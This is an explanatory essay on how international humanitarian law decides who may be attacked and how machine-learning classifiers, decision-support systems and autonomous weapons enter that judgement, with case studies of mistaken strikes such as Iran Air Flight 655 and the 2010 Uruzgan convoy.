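# Using Machine Perception to Decide Who Is a Protected Person

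## Who counts as a protected person, and how does a machine come to judge it?

International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, distinguishes the people an enemy may attack from those it must spare. For most of the history of warfare, soldiers made that distinction by sight and from reports. Armed forces now also use software trained on examples to recognise people, objects and behaviour in images and other data, and its output can influence who is attacked.

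In a hypothetical case, a drone above a village at dusk records a figure on its thermal camera, walking along an irrigation ditch with something long over one shoulder. On the operator's screen, software draws a box around the figure and displays scores of 0.97 for "person" and 0.71 for "rifle". The object could be a rifle, a spade or a crutch. Before anyone fires, somebody has to determine what the object is, who the figure is and what the figure is doing, because each answer can change whether an attack would be lawful.

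The legal duty to settle these questions falls on human beings. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, places it on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Depending on how an army works, these may be the drone's operator, an officer far away or several people at once. Article 57 requires them to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither a civilian nor under special protection (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, 2010). *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the Red Cross committee, the humanitarian organisation that promotes this body of law, adds that these people cannot delegate the judgement to a machine process and that they remain accountable for it.

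### Whom an enemy may attack

Combatants are lawful targets. Article 43 of the Protocol defines them as members of the armed forces of a party to the conflict, including organised groups under a responsible command. *Civilians*, an entry in the online Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, cites the 2008 Martić case, in which the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that a member of an armed organisation does not gain civilian status by being unarmed or out of combat.

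Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to certain listed groups, which include people who spontaneously take up arms against an invader. A person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. This definition makes good legal sense because it leaves nobody unclassified, but it is awkward for anyone training software on examples, because the civilians in a war zone need not have anything visible in common.

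Civilians can lose their protection for a while. Article 51 shields them from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", and the treaty leaves that phrase undefined. In 2009 the ICRC published guidance with a test in three parts, which Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, set out as follows:

- Threshold of harm: the act must be likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects.
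- Direct causation: the harm must follow from the act in one causal step, or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part.
- Belligerent nexus: the act, by its design, must serve to cause that harm in support of one side and to the detriment of the other.

An act has to meet all of these conditions. A civilian who keeps lookout during an ambush takes a direct part, even if the ambush would have succeeded without a lookout. A person who plants and detonates a roadside bomb also takes a direct part, but someone who assembles its components does not.

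Under the guidance, a civilian loses protection for the duration of each specific act of direct participation, including the preparations and the journey there and back, while a member of an organised non-state armed group loses it for as long as they hold what the guidance calls a continuous combat function. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that states and courts have not agreed on these points firmly enough to make them customary law. Israel's Supreme Court, ruling on targeted killings, counted people as direct participants if they plan an attack, send others to carry it out, or collect intelligence on the army. It excluded a person who sells fighters food or medicine, and said that the many "gray" cases in between need to be examined one by one. Anyone labelling training examples for this category would therefore have to take sides in a legal dispute.

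Combatants can also gain protection. Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat* ("out of the fight"). This covers anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is unconscious or otherwise unable to defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The article applies when the attacker recognises that a person is *hors de combat* or should have recognised it in the circumstances, so an honest failure to notice is not automatically an excuse.

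Medical personnel and chaplains can belong to an army and wear its uniform, but Article 43 excludes them from combatants, so a uniform does not prove that its wearer is a lawful target. *Victim status*, Every Casualty's guide for people who record war deaths, lists other groups that customary law specifically protects, including humanitarian relief workers, peacekeepers and journalists.

The figure by the ditch might belong to almost any of these groups. A farmer with a spade is a civilian, and so is a farmer with a rifle who takes no part in the fighting. A soldier with a rifle is a lawful target, but a wounded soldier on a crutch may be *hors de combat*.

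"Protected person" is shorthand here for anyone an enemy may not attack at a given moment: civilians taking no direct part in hostilities, fighters who are *hors de combat*, and medical and religious personnel. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 uses the term more narrowly. Zwanenburg (2025) explains in *Are "Unprivileged Belligerents" Protected by the Civilians Convention and, If So, How?* that Article 4 covers people in the hands of a party to the conflict or an occupying power of which they are not nationals. The treaty is chiefly about how a power must treat people under its control, and its definition leaves out the power's own citizens, some nationals of neutral and allied states, and anyone the other Geneva Conventions already cover.

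A person can be protected in one sense and not the other. A wounded soldier falls outside Article 4 because another convention protects the wounded, yet no enemy may attack him while he is *hors de combat*. A resident of occupied territory who is shooting at the occupier's troops may be covered by Article 4 and still be a lawful target at that moment. Lawyers have argued for decades over whether Article 4 covers such irregular fighters, most sharply after the United States denied the Convention's protection to detainees in Afghanistan and Iraq. Zwanenburg finds nothing in the text of Article 4 that excludes them as such. The dispute concerns detention and treatment and does not determine whom a drone crew may fire on.

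### From sensor data to a label

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. To build one that can tell a rifle from a spade, engineers collect images, people label what each one shows, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Nobody writes out the rules for telling the two apart. This kind of recognition is called learned perception.

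The input is always a set of measurements. An ordinary camera supplies a grid of brightness values, and a thermal camera supplies a grid of heat values. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, built separate greyscale, thermal and night-vision datasets, among others, to see how detectors perform as conditions vary. From such measurements the program computes a single number *z* for a class and, in the simplest design, converts it into a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function:

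p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

*Evaluating a classifier*, a teaching page from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, gives an example with only one measurement, *x*, and the rule z = 0.9x − 0.4. If x is 1, z is 0.5 and the score is about 0.62. If x is 2, z is 1.4 and the score is about 0.80. An image detector computes *z* from many thousands of pixel values with a far longer formula, but it can convert *z* to a score in the same way.

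To turn a score into a label, someone has to set a threshold, the value at or above which the program reports the class as present. Both of the cases just worked out are positive at a threshold of 0.5, but only the one that scored 0.80 is positive at 0.7. The EPFL page calls setting the threshold "a choice", and that choice affects what appears on the drone's screen. Given the same picture, the software marks the figure as armed at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.8. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, part of the company's machine-learning course, warns that 0.5 can be a poor threshold when one class is rare or one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

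The designers' choice of classes also matters. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) describes a test of publicly available detectors on newly collected military images, taken from the air and from the ground. The researchers tested each detector as it came and again after further training on VisDrone, a civilian collection of drone images. They scored it on two classes, "person" and "vehicle", and put cars and buses in the same class as tanks. These broad classes let them evaluate methods trained on civilian images, but a detector could score perfectly on the test without distinguishing civilians from soldiers.

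Research on recognising people from the air has mostly pursued goals other than determining their legal status. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 150 papers from ten years and groups the work into detecting people, identifying them, and re-identifying them, which means matching a person to an earlier sighting. These tasks don't establish whether someone is a lawful target, so a person or another program has to draw that conclusion.

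### Where labels enter targeting

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) simplifies military targeting into four phases. Commanders set overall goals, staff identify targets and draw up lists, forces carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result. The phases often overlap. Labels from trained perception models can enter more than one phase, through two kinds of system.

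A decision-support system is software that filters information, makes forecasts or proposes options, including targets, for people to approve. Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, report its use mainly from the second phase onwards. It can nominate someone as a potential target because data on their daily habits correlate with data on existing suspects, or track someone already on a list. People make the final decision, but according to the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, such systems "directly and often significantly" influence them. The influence begins early, because operators give most attention to the candidates the software ranks highest.

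An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Its sensors measure heat, shape, movement or other signals, and it strikes when the measurements match a stored "target profile". The user does not choose exactly who or what will trigger the strike, and may not know in advance. Such a weapon does not need learned perception. The ICRC counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, and notes that air-defence systems that qualify as autonomous generally run on simple rules.

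If an autonomous weapon classifies a civilian as a combatant, Blanchard and Bruun write, it will attack that civilian unless something intervenes. With a decision-support system, someone must accept the false label and act on it before it can cause harm. This gives a person a chance to catch the error, but how much that helps depends on how closely they check.

The line between the two is less firm than the definitions suggest, because a change of setting can move the same equipment from one category to the other. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system, in which the operator decides to engage a target in manual mode and the system engages by itself in "auto-fire" mode.

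According to the ICRC, autonomous weapons other than mines have so far been used mostly against objects such as missiles, radars and warships. Decision-support systems already help to nominate individual people as targets, so for now people are labelled mainly by software that advises humans. That may change. In August 2026 the United Nations and the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close" to machines targeting humans autonomously (Al-Monitor, 2026).

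### Two errors and their sources

A system that sorts people into protected persons and lawful targets can make two kinds of error. Missed protection means classing a protected person as unprotected, for instance by mistaking a farmer's spade for a rifle and the farmer for a fighter. Mistaken protection means classing an unprotected person as protected, for instance by mistaking a gunman on his way to an ambush for a farmer. The first error can lead to the death of someone the law protects, and the second also has victims if the gunman reaches the ambush.

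Engineers usually call errors false positives or false negatives, but which term applies depends on which class the designer calls "positive". A civilian classed as a fighter is a false positive in a program that looks for targets and a false negative in one that looks for civilians.

Both errors also occur far from any battlefield:

- A self-driving car commits missed protection when its software takes a pedestrian for a shadow and does not brake, and mistaken protection when it brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag.
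- An online age check commits missed protection when it passes a 13-year-old as an adult, and mistaken protection when it turns away an adult as a child.

Either error can begin in the perception, in a record or in an inference, and finding out which is useful because the remedies differ.

A wrong perception is a false description of what is in front of the sensor, such as when the software reports a spade as a rifle. Better cameras, a closer view or more suitable training images may help.

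A system with faultless perception can still misjudge whether someone is protected if its records are wrong or outdated. Suppose the software correctly matches a man to a name on a list of fighters, but he left the armed group a year ago and nobody removed his name. Under the ICRC's guidance, he regained full civilian protection when he gave up his combat function. Blanchard and Bruun point out that AI systems need relevant, complete and accurate data to work reliably, and that many things in war degrade data.

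An inference can be wrong even when the facts behind it are correct. A system may correctly identify a rifle but wrongly infer that the man carrying it is a fighter, when he is guarding his sheep. It may also infer that a driver belongs to an armed group because he visits the same houses as known fighters, when he is taking their children to a clinic. Errors of inference are not always easy to distinguish from errors of perception. The ICRC argues that a soldier laying down a weapon and raising his hands could look like one about to shoulder a weapon and fire, once sensors have reduced the two movements to data. Whether the error then lies in the measurement or its interpretation depends on how much the sensors recorded.

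The same paper gives a clearer example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he steals them for personal gain, but if he does it to help the enemy, in the ICRC's view he is taking a direct part in hostilities and is a lawful target while he does so. The ICRC concludes that judgements of this kind cannot be reduced to numerical values in a target profile. A human watching the video would not know the thief's motive either, and the ICRC concedes that such determinations are already hard for people. But a person can hold fire and look for other evidence, whereas an autonomous weapon strikes as soon as its measurements fit the profile.

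## What does the law require when a person's status is in doubt?

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, anyone whose civilian status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) sets a similar rule for objects. It covers things "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as houses, schools and places of worship. If an attacker doubts whether the enemy is using one of them in a way that effectively helps its military action, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not.

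The rule for persons applies to anyone. The rule for objects is narrower, as Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at the US Military Academy, point out in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). It excludes objects that often have both military and civilian uses, such as vehicles and communications facilities, and it covers only doubt about how the enemy is using an object, not doubt about whether its location gives it military value. So when a drone crew sees a truck leave the village, the rule of doubt applies to the driver but not to the truck.

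### Why persons are "considered" and objects "presumed"

The Protocol's negotiators first used "presumed" in both articles. According to the conference records that Nasu and Watts cite, they changed the word in Article 50(1) to avoid confusion with the presumption of prisoner-of-war status in Article 45(1). Under Article 45(1), a captor must presume that a person who took part in the fighting and claims to be a prisoner of war is one, until a competent tribunal decides the matter.

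Both rules can apply to the same man on the same day. While he is at large in plain clothes and his enemies cannot tell whether he is a civilian or a combatant, they must treat him as a civilian. Once they have captured him and he claims prisoner-of-war status, they must treat him as a prisoner of war, a status that belongs mainly to combatants. Two opposite presumptions would have been hard to explain to the soldiers who had to apply them. Several delegations had asked for wording that a soldier could readily understand, and the records give this as a further reason for the change.

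Nasu and Watts conclude more broadly from this history that Article 50(1) asks soldiers only to act honestly on the information they have, and not to shoot first and ask questions later. They reason that a legal presumption comes with burdens and standards of proof, which suit a tribunal sitting after a capture but not soldiers in combat, who have neither the time nor the training to apply them. The records support the point that the rule is less formal than a legal presumption, but give less support to the idea that "considered" makes it weaker. An instruction to treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian is at least as firm as an instruction to presume that he is one, and the article does not mention any evidence that would rebut it.

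Objects cannot be taken prisoner, so the risk of confusion did not arise for them, and the drafters kept "presumed" in Article 52(3). Some delegations tried to exempt objects in the "contact zone", where opposing ground forces face each other and routinely fight from civilian buildings. The attempt failed, although the conference's rapporteur warned against adopting a requirement that "we know in advance is unlikely to be lived up to". At that stage, the American delegation argued that a soldier risking his life could not be expected to give doubtful objects, "as distinguished from people", the benefit of a presumption. This concern about practicality became one of the reasons the United States stayed out of the Protocol.

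Article 41, on people who are *hors de combat*, has no clause on doubt. It protects anyone who "is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such. Its starting point is the reverse of Article 50's, because a soldier remains a lawful target until he meets that test. If a soldier lies motionless and nobody can tell whether he is unconscious or waiting in ambush, Article 41 creates no presumption that he is protected.

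How the drone crew must treat the figure by the ditch therefore depends largely on what they are unsure of. If they cannot tell whether he is a soldier or a farmer, they must treat him as a farmer. No such default protects him if they know he is an enemy soldier but cannot tell whether he is carrying a rifle or leaning on a crutch.

### How much doubt is enough?

The Protocol does not define "doubt". Loren Voss, a specialist in national security law, notes in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War* (2023) that no authority or scholar holds that even the slightest doubt rules out an attack. If it did, armies could hardly attack irregular fighters, because there is some doubt in almost any attack on a person without a uniform. Mina Radončić and Ash Stanley-Ryan, who survey the positions of states and scholars in Articles of War's *The Presumption of Civilian Status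 in Cases of Doubt* (2025), agree that an attacker does not need "absolute conviction", but find little else that is settled.

When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that the rule applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the facts reasonably available. Denmark's military manual discusses cases in which the presumption does not apply, and Australia's gives people the benefit of the doubt. Another state's manual takes nearly the opposite position to Britain's and protects a person until the armed forces "are sure that he or she is not" a civilian.

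Norway's manual instead requires the commander to weigh any doubt that remains after all feasible precautions against the consequences of not attacking. Suppose a guard sees two men with identical heavy bags, one walking towards a crowded barracks and the other away from it, and is equally unsure about both. Under the Norwegian formula he may be able to fire on the first man but not the second, because holding fire could lead to many deaths in the first case and few in the second. On a literal reading of Article 50(1), if his doubt is serious enough to count, he must treat both men as civilians. The Norwegian formula probably describes how soldiers decide, but it brings military need into a rule whose text does not mention it.

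In 2003 the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal gave judgment in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general tried over attacks on civilians in besieged Sarajevo. It asked whether someone in the attacker's position, with the information then available, could reasonably have believed that the person attacked was a combatant. Military lawyers cite this test as guidance for soldiers, and the manual that requires forces to be "sure" also refers to it, which softens that requirement. But the tribunal was deciding criminal guilt, and a soldier may break the rule even if no court would convict him.

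The ICRC has also avoided an absolute standard. Its study of customary law calls for "a careful assessment" in situations of doubt, and its 2009 guidance on direct participation measures doubt against how sure an attacker could reasonably have become at the time. A team that has watched a house for two weeks can be much surer than a sentry with two seconds to react. If the ICRC is right, the law expects more of an attacker who has more time and better sensors, so an army that buys better cameras and software takes on a higher standard of care, at least when it has time to use them.

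None of these formulas gives a numerical level of acceptable doubt. Voss questions whether anyone could set such levels before an operation, because they depend so much on the situation, and describes the judgement as intuitive and based on experience. Software needs a threshold before it can report anything, so its designers have to choose one themselves.

### Doubt about what a civilian is doing

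Much of the disagreement comes from treating different kinds of doubt as one. Consider a woman talking on the phone on the roof of her house as an enemy convoy approaches. Soldiers in the convoy may wonder whether she belongs to an armed group, which is doubt about status. Even if they know she is a local teacher, they may wonder whether she is talking to her sister or reporting their position to an ambush party, which is doubt about conduct. They may also wonder whether fighters are using the house as an observation post, which is doubt about an object's use.

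Article 50(1) clearly covers the doubt about status, and Article 52(3) clearly covers the doubt about the house, but neither expressly covers the doubt about the telephone call. Article 50(1) concerns doubt about "whether a person is a civilian", and the teacher is a civilian no matter whom she is calling. She is a lawful target only if she is taking a direct part in hostilities.

ICRC guidance holds that people deserve the benefit of the doubt about their conduct as well. The Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts split on the point. But according to Radončić and Stanley-Ryan, Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, holds that a civilian who chooses to behave in a way that raises the doubt should not benefit from it, and that an attacker could presume the civilian is taking part in the fighting and attack. People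 who favour a narrow presumption in civilians' favour argue that it gives civilians a reason to stay away from the fighting. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli international lawyer, makes the more limited point that enemy soldiers "can hardly be blamed" if they misread the situation and fire on someone bearing arms in a conflict zone.

Nils Melzer, who defends the ICRC's position, answers that doubt often has little to do with the civilian's choices. A driver who approaches a military checkpoint may alarm the soldiers just by being there. Radončić and Stanley-Ryan add that people cannot always leave a city under attack, or stay indoors until the war ends, and that not everyone who carries a firearm or runs from soldiers is a plausible target. They also put part of the blame on defenders, because a government that loosens its gun laws in wartime, or calls on patriotic citizens to join cyber attacks,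 makes its own civilians harder to tell from fighters. They say such a government should not let its civilians believe they are safe.

The dispute depends largely on whether civilians can foresee how their behaviour will look. Schmitt's argument is strongest for a man who runs towards a firefight with a rifle, since he can expect to be shot at. It is weak for the teacher on the roof. Blanchard and Bruun describe software that nominates people because their daily habits resemble those of existing suspects. The argument is weaker still in that case, because people cannot avoid a pattern they do not know about.

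### The American reversal of 2023

The United States never ratified the Protocol, and for eight years its Defense Department denied that any rule about doubtful status bound American forces. In the first edition of its *Law of War Manual* (2015), the department wrote that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects" under customary international law. Customary law arises from general practice that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation, and it can bind states that have not joined a treaty. In the department's view, commanders could act on the information they had in doubtful cases, as long as they did not attack on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations".

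The department's two main reasons were that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and that it would give fighters a motive to look like civilians, because their enemy would have to hesitate before attacking anyone who might be one. Real civilians would then face greater danger. W. Hays Parks, a retired colonel and combat veteran who contributed to drafts of the Manual, had similarly argued that the Protocol's presumption "shifts the burden entirely onto a force engaged in offensive operations".

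Academics and politicians criticised this position for years. Their main objection, according to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note in the American Journal of International Law, was that the presumption was widely recognised as customary law and that Pentagon officials had earlier misread the status of the Protocol's provisions. In March 2022 the department's general counsel, Caroline Krass, promised a congressional committee that she would review the matter. The department published the result on 31 July 2023. Commanders and other decision-makers now "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. If there is no information that a person belongs to the armed forces, the commander must presume that the person is a civilian.

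The new section gives commanders considerable discretion. They need an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective, but there is no "fixed standard of evidence or proof". What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians if the decision is wrong, the risk to friendly forces and the military advantage expected. Commanders who meet these conditions and take feasible precautions may attack "even if they have some doubt". Mere speculation is not enough. In the Manual's example, a man is not a target simply because he is of military age.

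Nasu and Watts object that the department has gone further than the Protocol. Article 50(1) applies only where there is doubt, whereas the Manual starts by presuming that every person and object is protected. They fear that this will make American troops hesitate and make it easier to accuse them of unlawful killing. They ask whether a soldier may aim at someone, or measure the range with a laser, while still presuming that the person is protected, and whether a headquarters can overcome the presumption on behalf of everyone below it. They also cannot find the legal basis in the text for the change, and they ask whether the United States will now accuse states of breaking the law if they do not follow the presumption.

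Krass announced the change in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. She described the presumption as a legal duty and the protection of civilians as a moral necessity and a strategic imperative. She added that the law still allowed commanders to act "at the speed of relevance", including in high-intensity conflict. Schmitt was among those who welcomed the revision, although he takes a permissive view of cases where participation is in doubt.

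Voss gives the best reasons to think the practical change is modest. Under the old text a person had no presumed status, and under the new one he is presumed to be a civilian, but a commander seems to need the same evidence before attacking in either case. The US Army had already applied the presumption in practice, and its handbook for commanders gave operational and policy reasons for doing so. The new text may still have a psychological effect, because someone who starts by regarding a person as protected may weigh ambiguous evidence differently.

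This also weakens the complaint by Nasu and Watts. They are right that the Manual's presumption applies even before doubt arises. But when a soldier faces an enemy in uniform, the available information already indicates a lawful target and immediately rebuts the presumption. The presumption affects decisions when the evidence is thin, and the Protocol covers those same cases.

A more serious limit comes from a passage that the department did not change. The Manual still counts civilians as direct participants if they "effectively and substantially contribute" to the enemy's ability to conduct or sustain combat operations. Representative Sara Jacobs and Senator Richard Durbin called this definition a "global outlier" in a letter to Krass, and Voss warns that it could cover workers at an oil refinery whose revenue helps pay for a war. A commander could be certain that such a worker is a civilian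 and still treat him as a lawful target.

The 2023 wording appears to be still in force in December 2026. Akshaya Kumar, the crisis advocacy director at Human Rights Watch, quoted it in April as the department's authoritative guidance (Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*), and no later edition appears to have replaced it. The department's legal and civilian protection staff have changed much more. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) records that Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished teams that worked to limit harm to civilians. Kumar cites an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that 90 per cent of the department's civilian harm mitigation teams had gone. Part of the work of such staff is to check whether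 a target matches its description on file, and the law makes this check a separate duty.

### The duty to verify

Article 57 requires even a commander who feels sure of a target to do "everything feasible to verify" it. This duty is also wider than the presumption of civilian status, because attackers must verify that the Protocol does not prohibit the attack for any other reason. Article 41 does not presume that the soldier on the crutch is *hors de combat* in case of doubt, but the drone crew still has to try to find out whether he is.

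"Feasible" limits the duty. The American Manual defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible", taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Its examples, which the 2024 note in the American Journal of International Law sets out, include:

- reviewing how accurate and reliable the supporting information is
- comparing the location with lists of sites that forces must not strike
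- looking at the target again through surveillance
- reviewing previously approved targets at reasonable intervals
- issuing a warning or an order and watching how people react

What is feasible also depends on rank. A platoon under fire cannot order new satellite images, but a headquarters that has spent months compiling a target list can. Kumar cites commentators who extend the duty to gather information up to the highest levels of command. The ICRC's *Practice Relating to Rule 1* records that Canada's 2001 manual requires commanders to make reasonable, good-faith efforts both to gather intelligence and to review what they have. Intelligence analysts do much of this work, and *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* (Voss, 2025) examines their part in deciding what counts as a military objective.

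Armed forces put the duty into practice through their rules of engagement, the directives on when, where, how and against whom troops may use force. These rules commonly require "positive identification", which a card carried by American ground forces in the 2003 invasion of Iraq defined as a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target. A soldier can therefore positively identify a sniper without knowing who he is. Positive identification is not a term of the Protocol. Commanders can set the requirement above the legal minimum and later lower it, but never below that minimum.

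The presumption and the duty to verify depend on each other. Without the duty, an attacker could escape the presumption by not examining the evidence, and so may never have any doubt. On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, missiles hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed at least 165 people, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. A preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base, although a fence had separated the two for about ten years and the school's playground was visible in satellite images. Officers reportedly drew up the coordinates from the old record without checking it against current imagery.

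On these facts, the presumption in Article 52(3) was not triggered, because the record left nobody in doubt. Only a check would have raised the question. According to Just Security's analysis, the strike is therefore hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target, whatever the targeting staff sincerely believed. A high-confidence label from a classifier can keep people from doubting a target's status, just as an unambiguous database entry can, and the duty to verify applies to both.

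The duty to verify would also be incomplete without the presumption. Checks often end without an answer because the drone runs low on fuel, cloud covers the village, or two analysts disagree about the object on the figure's shoulder. By then the attacker may have done everything feasible, and if doubt remains, Article 50(1) requires that the person be considered a civilian. The British and Norwegian formulas likewise concern the doubt that remains after commanders have assessed the facts or taken precautions, and neither government treats doubt as an excuse for skipping the checks.

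### What binds states outside the Protocol

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, but the United States, Israel and several other military powers have not. Those states must still follow customary law and the other treaties they have accepted, though some of the rules are more firmly established than others.

| Rule | Force outside the Protocol |
|---|---|
| Distinguish civilians from combatants (Article 48) | Custom; the United States and Israel both accept the principle |
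| Verify targets (Article 57) | Widely recognised as custom, and the United States accepts the general rule of precautions |
| Do not attack people who are *hors de combat* (Article 41) | Custom |
| Treat a doubtful person as a civilian (Article 50(1)) | Custom according to many lawyers, with its scope in dispute; US policy has recognised a legal duty since 2023 |
| Presume that a civilian object is not in military use (Article 52(3)) | Binding by treaty for mines and booby traps on parties to a separate weapons protocol, including the United States; less settled for other attacks |
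| Presume that a captured fighter is a prisoner of war (Article 45(1)) | The Third Geneva Convention already protects a captive in doubtful cases until a tribunal decides |

The customary status of Article 50(1) is the hardest to determine. Radončić and Stanley-Ryan regard the presumption as generally accepted custom with an unclear scope, while Nasu and Watts call its customary status unsettled. The ICRC is sympathetic to the presumption in the commentary to its study of custom but does not list it as a separate rule. Evidence is scarce because states seldom disclose how they choose targets. When a party to the Protocol gives people the benefit of the doubt, observers cannot easily tell whether it is following custom or the treaty. The American reversal is therefore significant evidence, because the Protocol did not oblige the United States to make it.

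The uncertainty matters most in wars between a state and an armed group, where the enemy seldom wears a uniform. Article 50(1) applies only to international conflicts, and the treaty rules for other conflicts contain no equivalent, so a person whose status is in doubt can rely only on the disputed customary rule.

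## How have soldiers mistaken civilians for lawful targets?

Official inquiries have reconstructed several attacks in which soldiers misjudged who or what they were attacking. In four of the best documented, American forces shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and struck a convoy in Uruzgan in 2010, a hospital in Kunduz in 2015 and a car in Kabul in 2021. In a fifth, Israeli soldiers killed three Israeli hostages in Gaza in 2023. In all five cases, the attackers thought they were firing at an enemy, although their own side already had evidence to the contrary.

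### How an airliner became an F-14

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. Seven minutes later two of the cruiser's missiles hit it, killing everyone on board, some 290 people. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used the ship's data tapes to compare what its sensors had measured with what its crew remembered.

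As the aircraft crossed the coast, an operator gave it the default label "unknown-assumed enemy". About three minutes later the label changed to F-14 fighter because of a mistake with a transponder, the device that answers a radio query with an identifying code. Flight 655 answered throughout in Mode III, which any aircraft can use. But the cruiser's identification supervisor saw a momentary answer in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that intelligence reports linked to Iranian F-14s. He had aimed his query at the airfield as the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds. The equipment did not follow a moving aircraft unless someone adjusted it by hand. The answer could have come from a military plane on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. He reported a possible F-14, and another operator attached that tag to the aircraft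 on the large screen the commanders used.

There was considerable evidence against the label. The ship's combat system never recorded a Mode II signal from the airliner. One officer said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, acknowledged this by raising a hand. On the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, two crew members judged that the plane was carrying pilgrims. They say they told an officer, who did not recall hearing it. The captain of the *Sides* also did not consider the plane a threat. The *Vincennes* supervisor had checked the airline timetable, but the flight was 27 minutes late and he found no match.

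Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. During the last minute an operator repeatedly reported, eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own console showed it climbing. Rogers's air-warfare adviser passed the report on without looking at the console in front of him. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts information to fit what he expects. Fogarty allowed for the simpler possibility that the operator had read out the aircraft's shrinking distance and his listeners had taken it for altitude.

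Senior officers disagreed about how much these mistakes mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, the practice of assuming that unidentified aircraft were hostile contributed more to the outcome than the mistaken F-14 label did. That practice was also the opposite of the Protocol's rule of doubt, which the United States had not accepted.

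The Navy's reason for its default was the attack on the frigate *Stark* in May 1987, when the crew failed to treat an approaching Iraqi aircraft as hostile and the aircraft's missiles killed 37 sailors. After this case of mistaken protection, commanders received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. Fogarty listed the *Stark* among the influences on Rogers's decision.

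Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, calls automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a primary cause of the disaster. She writes that the cruiser's Aegis combat system mislabelled the airliner with a fighter's icon and that the crew disregarded contrary data, such as the aircraft's size. Fogarty's findings do not fit this account well. A crew member attached the label that others deferred to, Aegis tracked the climb correctly, and its radar operators could not tell how large an aircraft was. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

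Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct and recommended no discipline. Crist still sent the air-warfare adviser a letter of censure, which the Secretary of Defense ordered withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

### Men, children and prayers in Uruzgan

On 21 February 2010 a Predator drone followed three vehicles carrying about 30 civilians through Uruzgan province in southern Afghanistan. American special forces and Afghan troops were operating nearby, around the village of Khod. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* describes how the special forces mistook the convoy for a Taliban force trying to outflank them. Helicopters then fired missiles and rockets into the vehicles. The attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

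According to the military's report on the attack, two children were seen among the vehicles beforehand. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the inquiry, found that the drone's crew, at an air base in Nevada, "ignored or downplayed" signs that the group was not an attacking force (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*, 2010). He also blamed the command posts that should have examined the crew's reports. General Stanley McChrystal, the NATO commander, punished six officers.

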